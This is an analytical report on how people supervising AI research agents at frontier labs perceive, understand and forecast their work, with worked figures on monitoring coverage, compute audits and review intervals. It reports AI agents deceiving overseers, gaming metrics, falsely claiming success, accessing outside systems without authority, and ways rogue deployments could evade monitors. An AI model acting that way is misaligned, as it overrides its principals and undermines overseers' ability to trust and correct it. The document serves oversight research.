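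Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations. People checked 62 that it marked as high-risk and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. The harm was that Anthropic had an inaccurate picture of its own safeguards. Its February 2026 risk report had not covered the contractor system. According to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), Anthropic has since downgraded the verdict in that report. An executive who relied on the original verdict would have been counting on a safeguard that was off.

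A supervisor has to know what share of activity the records cover, which requires a measure of total activity from a source other than the records. A company that monitors all 95 systems on its list can report 100 percent coverage. If five unlisted systems also exist, the true figure is 95 percent, and the company cannot discover this from its monitoring data.

OpenAI says its measurements of agent use cover "most, but not all" of that use, because the tools researchers rely on change so quickly. It doesn't give a percentage, so the missing share could be 1 percent or 40 percent. OpenAI made these measurements for a public account of research speed, and its security staff may have more complete data. But their data could also have gaps, since researchers can start using a new tool before anyone starts recording its use.

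A company can check its log against an independent total, the chip-hours available from the chips it owns. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, which gives 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If the log accounts for 1.5 million and the chips were idle 7 percent of the time, about 62,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, the equivalent of some 370 chips working all week. Dean and Larsen ask companies to estimate idle compute separately, including spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Without a separate estimate, a company could attribute any unexplained computing to idle time.

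This check works best on large discrepancies. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosed compute allocation to about 6 percent, even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Six percent of 10,000 chips is 600 chips, enough to run many agents. An agent may also use rented computers outside the company, or send its requests to a shared model server, where they mix with other users' requests.

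Staff can look for smaller gaps by launching harmless test runs without telling the people who keep the records. If 100 randomly chosen test runs all appear in the records, staff can be about 95 percent confident that the records miss fewer than 3 percent of runs of that kind. Staff can also estimate how many runs are missing by comparing two separate records, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one record contains 900 runs and another, such as network traffic, contains 800, with 760 runs in both. The estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 760, or about 947. The two records together contain 940 different runs, so about seven are probably missing from both.

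Both methods assume that the missing runs are like the recorded ones. An agent trying to stay hidden would probably avoid both records, making the estimate too low. A company can use these methods to measure careless record-keeping, but not to rule out deliberate concealment.

### Could agents run without anyone knowing?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, investigated concealment by AI agents in early 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents that operates without any person knowing about it or having allowed it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' agents could have set up a minimal one and had a motive to do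 so. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

The conclusion about ability draws on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and evidence of how companies used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were considerably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

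METR also tested whether monitoring would catch such behaviour. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

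METR found that agents could not hide a large operation from people who were actively looking. This leaves open how long one might last if nobody had a reason to look. Unexplained compute use in the logs could give supervisors a reason to investigate. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassuring finding about early 2026 does not extend to the models that companies use now.

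### What reaches a person at Anthropic

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

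Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the publication, gives the main results:

| Measurement | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Agents active at the same time on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 | August 2026 |
| Agent actions that pass through a monitor | 100 percent | August 2026 |
| Blocked | 0.002 percent | August 2026 |
| Cases that people review | About 50 a week | August 2026 |
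| Share of AI research compute that goes to safety research | 6 percent | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Share of compute for AI-led AI research that goes to safety research | 12 percent | 13–20 July 2026 |

By the same account, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August and was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent. None of the work was fully autonomous, so people were mainly supervising in the work that Claude led.

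The fraction of flagged activity that a person sees is the number of cases people review divided by the number the monitors flag. The block rate gives a rough estimate. If the 0.002 percent rate is a share of actions, the monitors block one action in 50,000. If 30,000 agents were active all week and each took one action a minute, they would take about 302 million actions, and the monitors would block about 6,000. Fifty reviews would cover fewer than 1 percent of those. If each agent instead took one action every ten minutes, the monitors would block about 600 actions, and fifty reviews would cover about 8 percent.

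These percentages are probably too high for all flagged activity, because monitors can flag an action without blocking it, but one review may cover a long series of blocked actions by the same agent. The fifty weekly reviews would match the blocked actions one for one only if each agent acted about once every two hours, which is implausibly slow for software. People at Anthropic therefore almost certainly see a small minority of the actions the monitors block, and hardly any of those they let through.

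That may be reasonable, since many flags are likely to be false alarms or repeats that a second automated check can dismiss. Fifty well-chosen cases could teach staff more than five thousand random ones. The value of staff review then depends on how well the automated checks choose cases, which neither the block rate nor the coverage figure measures. A monitor that examined every action and missed every harmful one would also have 100 percent coverage. According to Park's summary, outsiders would need the monitors' detection rate on known cases of misbehaviour, and an independent team that tries to defeat the monitors, to verify the oversight figures.

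The compute figures are useful to the public but too coarse for a research lead. They cover one week, about two months before publication, and divide the work into broad categories. The safety share could stay at 6 percent while every project within it changed. According to Park, outsiders would need the category definitions to check such figures, and would have to rerun the classification on a random sample. Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe, about every two weeks, perhaps thirty projects chosen at random from those it says do not advance capabilities.

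### What staff knew in July 2026

Supervisors can have an accurate list of runs and still not know what the agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Because OpenAI was using these agents in its own evaluation, a list of active runs could have included every one of them, with the correct owner and purpose, without showing that they had left the test environment. METR later investigated how the agents collaborated, as well as how they behaved and reasoned. A list of runs doesn't record collaboration either, so monitoring staff need to know about contact between agents as well as which agent started which.

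Staff learned of at least one part of the incident fairly quickly. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs code in isolated environments for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Staff can order a shutdown that broad without knowing which agents are involved, but it also stops legitimate work. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while research teams adapted. With a reliable record of what each agent had accessed, staff might have been able to stop fewer of them, though few people would have wanted to trust such a record that day.

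After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, other companies knew what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company searched its old transcripts in response. By 30 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

Anthropic took longer to discover a fourth case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January and that Anthropic did not find out until August. All four cases occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Staff believed these evaluations had no internet access, and the model's instructions stated this, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

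The company therefore had a transcript of the January case for about seven months without knowing about the case. Supervisors wrongly believed that the agents could not reach the internet, so they had no reason to search the transcripts. Reading them all was not feasible. At one minute each, 481 million transcripts would take about 8 million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working for a year. An automatic test of the connection at the start of each evaluation would have taken far less work than the search, and staff would have learned whether the agents could reach the internet before the agents did anything.

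People outside a company depend on both what it notices and what it tells them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. An outside assessor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company failed to detect an incident or failed to disclose it. Assessors therefore need direct access to incident records, including records of incidents the company considers minor.

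OpenAI expanded the coverage of its monitoring systems after the Hugging Face incident, so some activity must have gone unmonitored before. METR has also red-teamed the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, testing it by trying to defeat it. Without figures for the share of activity monitored before and after the expansion, outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was or whether any of it remains.

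### Do supervisors have the facts they need?

Laboratories should find perception the easiest level to reach, because software can continuously record nearly all the relevant facts. A company with monitoring as broad as Anthropic's can probably establish most of these facts about known agents on its main platforms once someone asks. That is enough for a researcher checking their own runs or a lead dividing up compute.

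It is inadequate for containing agents. In the cases above, staff were wrong about a connection, a filter or the isolation of a group of agents, and they did not discover the error from their records in time. Two of the errors lasted more than six months. Nothing published so far shows that a leading company has measured, against an independent total, what share of its agents' activity is missing from its records. Until one has, a supervisor who sees no sign of trouble should treat that as weak evidence that there is none.

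## What must supervisors understand about why experiments were chosen and what they showed?

Suppose a research lead sees that a run has finished, that it used 4,000 chip-hours and that the model's test score rose by two points. To decide whether to pay for a larger run, the lead also needs comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. Here, that means knowing why the agents tried this idea instead of another, and whether the two-point rise is larger than chance variation in the score.

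### Seven questions about an experiment

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda on how people can interpret and direct the work of autonomous agents, contains the closest published list of what supervisors need to understand. The list includes the agents' key decisions and the reasons for them, the paths they did and did not explore, how closely the work follows the original goal, and any shortcut behind a reported success. A goal-directed task analysis of the five roles described earlier adds questions about who made the choice, what the result rules out, and what changed because of it. The table applies the combined list to an invented experiment in which agents remove near-duplicate documents from a model's training data.

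| Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| What was the hypothesis? | Removing near-duplicates will raise the model's score on questions it has not seen |
| What were the alternatives, and why did they lose? | More computer code in the data, which had not helped in an earlier run, and longer training, which cost too much |
| Who or what made the choice? | An agent ranked this idea first of six, and the researcher approved it without reading the other five |
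| What metric did the agents optimise, and what are its known flaws? | The score on 500 science questions, some of which may also be in the training data |
| How did they produce the result? | Three runs with the filter and three without, using equal compute, with all six reported |
| What does the result rule out? | A large loss on science questions for a model of this size, but not a loss on code or in a larger model |
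| What changed in the main system? | The filter is now on by default for the next large training run |

An adequate answer may be unflattering, as in the third row, where the researcher approved the idea but hardly chose it. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes its author's own habit of accepting one of the next steps an agent offers instead of typing a new one, and suggests putting the "do something different" option at the top of the menu. A project log would attribute all of those decisions to the person.

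A result rules something out only if the experiment could have come out differently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a project in which agents trained a model on a benign tone and found that it took no harmful actions beyond its training. In their final self-review, the agents called this finding "close to definitional". The human expert's main criticism was that the training dataset was too small and poorly justified. A supervisor would have needed to know about both problems, but each reviewer raised only one of them.

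The last question determines how carefully to check the others. OpenAI describes much of AI research as trying to get new improvements into one of its core models. Some results are only written up in a report, while others become default settings that affect every later model. If a result turns out to be wrong, someone has to know which models depend on it.

Nobody can answer all seven questions for every experiment. A researcher needs the answers for each result they accept, a research lead for the few experiments that justify a project, and an executive for the evidence behind a decision to scale up. What supervisors need to understand also depends on the type of research. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* separates work towards a fixed destination, such as making a program faster, from exploratory work in a direction, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely. A supervisor can test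 whether agents have reached a destination, but exploratory work has no such test, and one unnoticed error can invalidate every line of research that branches from it. In exploratory work, the alternatives that the agents rejected are often the most important thing to understand.

### The reason an agent gives and the cause of its choice

A language model generates an agent's explanation, and the stated reason may or may not be what led to the choice. Suppose an agent says it picked a dataset because the data were clean. It may have picked that dataset because its instructions mentioned it first. A supervisor could test this by repeating the request several times with the datasets in a different order. If the choice follows the order, cleanliness was probably not the cause.

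*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) describes an attempt to keep agents' explanations honest. Claude agents looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper on its method and motivation. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not invent a better explanation after seeing the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

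These checks can establish that an agent did what it described, but not why. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their private reasoning, and the project confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In eight of these, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, giving a different reason from the one in its private reasoning.

Comparing many choices can also reveal why agents made them. In the work on sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. Each paper had its own section on motivation, but Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. A supervisor who read only one of these papers could have mistaken the choice for an independent judgement.

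Why an agent chose an experiment is often unimportant. If the experiment takes few resources and other people can repeat it, a good result is useful even if the agent tried the idea for a bad reason. The why matters more when the same tendency will affect hundreds of later choices, or when the choice affects the agent's own oversight, as when it selects the safety tests for its successor.

### Understanding the experiment and understanding the model

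A supervisor could answer all seven questions without knowing how the trained model works inside. They would understand an experiment if they knew that a certain change in training raised a certain score under certain conditions, but to understand the model they would also need to know what it learned that raised the score. It is not obvious what a model's parameters do, and interpretability researchers try to work this out.

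A research lead who is comparing two ways to filter data usually needs to understand only the experiment. An executive who is deciding whether to release a model may also need to understand what changed inside it, because different internal changes can produce the same score. A model might do better on a deception test because it has become more honest, or because it has learned to recognise the test. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. That makes the second explanation less likely, but the evidence still comes from the model's behaviour, not its internals.

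### A case from April 2026

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much a supervisor may need to know to interpret a single number. In it, Claude agents studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

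Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small public models, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with about four billion. The teacher labelled examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and the student learned from those imperfect labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (performance of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's performance)

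A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent within five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had an isolated workspace, shared its findings with the others on a forum, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score.

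People chose the problem, models, data and metric, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. The agents came up with the specific hypotheses, ran the experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

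Besides setting direction, people in the project patched the test environment when agents cheated, disqualified entries, and decided which methods to try on other data and on a larger model. Without that work, nobody would have known how far to trust the 97 percent figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* therefore takes too narrow a view when it describes direction-setting as the only meaningful human role.

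### What a supervisor needed to know about the 97 percent

A research lead who heard only "97 percent against 23 percent" might have moved a large amount of compute to the agents' method. To read the result correctly, the lead needed to know at least the following:

- The figure is a share of a gap and not the student's accuracy. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and a student with correct labels 80 percent, recovering 97 percent of the gap would mean an accuracy of 79.4 percent, and recovering 23 percent would mean 64.6 percent.
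- The people and the agents did different jobs. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time.
- The agents could submit as many answers as they liked to the test that produced their final score. One of them trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest, and built the next generation from it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test had in effect become practice material. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) makes the general argument that final tests need protection from this kind of reuse.
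- Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them.
- The best method worked less well on some other data. It recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics and made the student worse at coding.
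- The researchers tried only one method on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which was within the range of chance.

The last point is easy to misread, even with both published accounts. Anthropic's announcement describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective. In the technical report, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods and give its score as 78 percent. A lead who read only the announcement would conclude that the 97 percent method had failed on a large model, when the test used the 78 percent method. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they applied that method poorly, so the test is weak evidence even against it.

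Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a method on harder or different examples from the same field. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed this check because the new examples contained the same patterns. A supervisor therefore had to know how the new test data differed from the old, as well as whether the method had passed.

The right conclusion is that agents can make rapid progress on a small problem with a clear score, but their best method may not work elsewhere. On the seventh question, probably nothing changed in the main system.

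Chen and colleagues' project in August had more success with a large model, though on a different problem. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. So the poor transfer in April was not a general limit on research by agents. But the 65 percent came from the same kind of automated audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score, so the concern about reusing a test applies here too.

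The August project also shows why a supervisor has to know a metric's flaws. Anthropic's summary reports that Claude improved behaviour in all ten categories without degrading the models' capabilities. But in the technical report, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state that the test could rule out a collapse in capabilities but could not show that they were unchanged. Someone deciding whether to use one of these methods in a product would need to know that limitation more than the summary's overall result.

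### Can a supervisor judge a choice that is better than their own?

Agents may eventually choose experiments better than their supervisors do. A supervisor might then reject good ideas because they look strange, or approve bad ones because they trust the agent.

Anthropic compared people's choices with its models' choices in real research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

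The person had chosen badly at these moments, so even a model no better than the researchers overall would probably have won more than half of them. Anthropic also ran the comparison at 127 moments where the person's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of those. If the best model won 64 percent of the weak moments and 20 percent of the strong ones, more than about 68 percent of people's decisions would have to be weak for the model to choose better overall. The judge could also see only the results of the person's choice, because nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

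The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is still useful evidence about the models, because all of them were tested on the same moments. For a supervisor, it means that an agent's alternative is most valuable when their own plan is poor and usually worse when their plan is good, so they benefit only if they can tell how good their own plan is.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts more directly, on complete research problems. It defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. A model or a human expert received one of eight AI research tasks and decided which experiments to run. The same coding agent did the programming for everyone, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

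Twenty-four experts took part, and the best expert attempt at each task served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as that standard, so on average it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. Each of the model's attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only about every fifteen months.

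Supervisors in this setting would already be judging many choices better than their own. But Jaffe and Sherburn also found two weaknesses that matter for supervision. The best experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Two other models became roughly half as efficient when the researchers withheld the scoring method. That test covered only four tasks and the drop was not statistically significant, but it is still a warning because people in a real laboratory often have to invent their own measure of progress.

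An agent's ranking of its own ideas may not reflect a careful comparison, so supervisors should be cautious about trusting it. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would have, but the study did not show that they were any better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.

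A supervisor can judge some aspects of an experiment even when it is better than the one they would have chosen. They can check that the hypothesis is testable, that the comparison is fair and that the gain is larger than chance variation. Recognising a sound experiment is often easier than thinking of one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, although they expect this to change if agents optimise only for results.

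Judging whether the experiment was the best one available is much harder, because nobody ran the others. Personal taste may not help much. In the August project, 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A laboratory could adapt Kanke's method and use a small share of its compute to run rejected experiments, chosen at random. If the agents' preferred experiments regularly turned out better than the rejected ones, supervisors would have grounds to trust the agents' choices even if they couldn't make those choices themselves.

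People would still have to decide which problem to work on and what counts as success. Almost all the evidence that agents have good judgement comes from tasks where someone else had already made both decisions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the two open-ended projects mentioned earlier, lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limitations.

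### What intervention rates can and cannot show

Companies publish how often people intervene and how often agents succeed, but not how well their supervisors understand experiments. Readers can easily take the published figures as signs of good supervision.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune instead described those hours as the time the agents took. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the figures cover the work that is easiest to judge.

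Anthropic staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude mid-task steadily less often over the year to mid-2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model also judged success, counting a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge notices therefore counts as a success.

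A low intervention rate can mean that the agents work well or that nobody is paying attention. Suppose agents go wrong in 40 of 100 tasks and supervisors notice 10 of the mistakes. They intervene 10 times, and 30 errors remain in the research. If better agents go wrong in only 10 tasks and supervisors notice every mistake, they also intervene 10 times, but no errors remain. To tell the cases apart, someone has to examine a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. Anthropic's success rate has risen so much that better agents are probably part of the explanation, but the rise doesn't show that supervisors still notice as large a share of the mistakes.

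A high intervention rate doesn't prove that a supervisor understands the work either. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes how its author, as part of a study of how to control AI systems, asked a coding agent to find a way around a safety feature. The agent reported success, and the author told it to refine the method. The author became suspicious only several exchanges later, then searched the long transcript and found that the agent had switched the feature off. Most ways of counting interventions would include the request to refine the method, but the author made that request on the basis of a result that did not exist.

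The author reports that other researchers have also failed to notice agents gaming their goals, even when managing only a handful of agents. This evidence is informal, comes from people especially interested in the problem, and gives no rate, but it shows that the difficulty starts well before anyone is supervising hundreds of agents. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, finds that more automation can hide failures instead of removing them.

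### Do supervisors understand the research?

Supervisors can understand a single experiment run by agents if they have time and access to the full record. Wen and colleagues did so in April, and their account is candid enough for an outsider to see most of the problems with the headline figure. But they were studying the agents, so they had good reason to look for flaws. A supervisor with a dozen other projects and a one-page summary would probably have missed several of them. Even Anthropic's announcement was unclear about which method had been tried on the larger model.

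Supervisors cannot understand every experiment. At 20 minutes each, the 1,601 methods from August would take one person about 67 working days. The ten best would take a little over three hours, and they are the right ones to start with because luck, cheating and a flawed metric all push a method up the ranking. A laboratory could reasonably require someone to answer the seven questions about any result before it changes the main system, and leave most other results to automated checks.

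Supervisors' comprehension is probably worse than their perception at the leading companies. Nobody can confirm from a log that a supervisor understands an experiment, and the published intervention and success rates would be much the same if many supervisors did not. Supervisors can judge results most reliably when they have chosen the problem and the metric themselves and can test the result on new data. When agents also choose the metric, supervisors should not treat a rising score as progress unless they can explain why that metric is the right one.

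## What must supervisors be able to foresee about where the research is heading?

Projection, the third level of situation awareness, is useful only while supervisors can still change the outcome. A researcher who misjudges a small experiment can usually run it again, but an executive who learns only after training that a model can break into secure systems has to protect a model that already exists.

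### Three ranges of foresight

Applying goal-directed task analysis to the five roles gives three ranges of projection. No known published source sets them out for AI research.

| Range | What supervisors need to foresee | Who needs it most | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | What the agents will do next without new instructions, and what it will cost | Researchers, research leads and monitoring staff | Let the agents continue, set a limit or stop them |
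| Weeks to months | The next model's abilities and its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave | Executives and outside assessors | Start a large training run now, or build safeguards first |
| Quarters to a year | How fast the whole process is moving, and whether it is speeding up | Executives and research leads | How often to review the research, and when to slow it |

Even in the short term, supervisors can have trouble foreseeing how much compute a request will lead to, because agents' plans often contain conditions. Suppose an agent requests 6,000 chip-hours for twelve pilot runs of 500 chip-hours each, and plans to start a run of 40,000 chip-hours if any pilot beats the current method. If the idea is worthless but each pilot has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed, the large run has a 46 percent chance of starting anyway. The expected total use is then about 24,400 chip-hours,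 four times the request. A research lead who foresees this can require the agent to repeat any pilot that appears to succeed before starting the large run, which cuts the chance of a wasted large run to about 3 percent.

### How selection produces properties nobody asked for

Foreseeing a model's dispositions is harder because researchers do not design most of them. Researchers train many versions of a model, keep the ones that score best and build on those, so dispositions that raise the score are kept whether or not anyone wanted them.

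Suppose a hundred versions of a model differ in real skill and in how well they exploit flaws in the test, and that these two traits are unrelated and vary equally. On average, the version with the highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in both. If researchers build the next hundred versions from that one and select again, both traits rise again. As real skill becomes harder to improve, exploitation accounts for more of the top version's lead over the average score. Once skill varies only half as much as exploitation, that share reaches 80 percent.

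A model can exploit a test by recognising it, flattering the grader or claiming success after failing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' own results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. Such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, so a supervisor who plans to give the next model harder work should expect more of it unless the training changes.

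Supervisors would need to see signs of this early, before several generations of models inherit the property:

- The score that agents optimise keeps rising, while the score on a test they have never seen levels off.
- Models report success on impossible tasks that staff have mixed in with the real ones. Every such report is false, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.
- Models mention more often in their written reasoning that they may be in a test.
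- Agents working separately settle on the same method, as they did in Anthropic's work on sycophancy, so that one flaw could affect all the results.

Supervisors may not be able to rely on models' written reasoning for long. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of being tested. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has seen more of the evidence than most people.

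### Why the interval between reviews matters

A supervisor's forecast has to stay valid until the next review. A measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table gives the growth between reviews.

| Doubling time | Monthly review | Quarterly review | Half-yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.10-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.81-fold |
| 4 months | 1.19-fold | 1.68-fold | 2.83-fold |
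| 2 months | 1.41-fold | 2.83-fold | 8-fold |

A company that waits for a fast-growing measure to get close to its limit will be late in strengthening its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards are adequate up to a certain level of the measure, and the company reviews the measure every quarter. If the measure doubles every four months, the company has to act when it reaches 59 percent of that level, because the measure could pass the level before the next review. If it doubles every two months, the company has to act at 35 percent. If staff also need two months to install stronger safeguards, these figures fall to 42 and 18 percent.

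Some real measures grow about this fast. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* puts its growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Anthropic has each new model try to speed up some training code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, or 2.2-fold growth between quarterly reviews.

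The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability can jump with each new model. A company could hold its quarterly review on Monday and start using a much stronger model on Tuesday, so it should also hold a review before each large training run and before staff start using a new model. Doubling a measure also doesn't necessarily double the danger. Code that runs twice as fast may create no new risk, while a small gain in hacking ability could defeat a particular safeguard.

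### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's published automation index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, where leading is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The reported share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August 2026.

A forecast from these two points depends heavily on the curve fitted to them. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51 percent in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it will be about 92 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

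The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work improves the next model. METR studied that improvement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

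METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ranges:

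- The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.
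- METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Progress can accelerate a great deal without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.7.

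The forecast depends on what is causing progress, because a new training method may run out of easy gains, while AI that speeds up research may produce AI that speeds it up more. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

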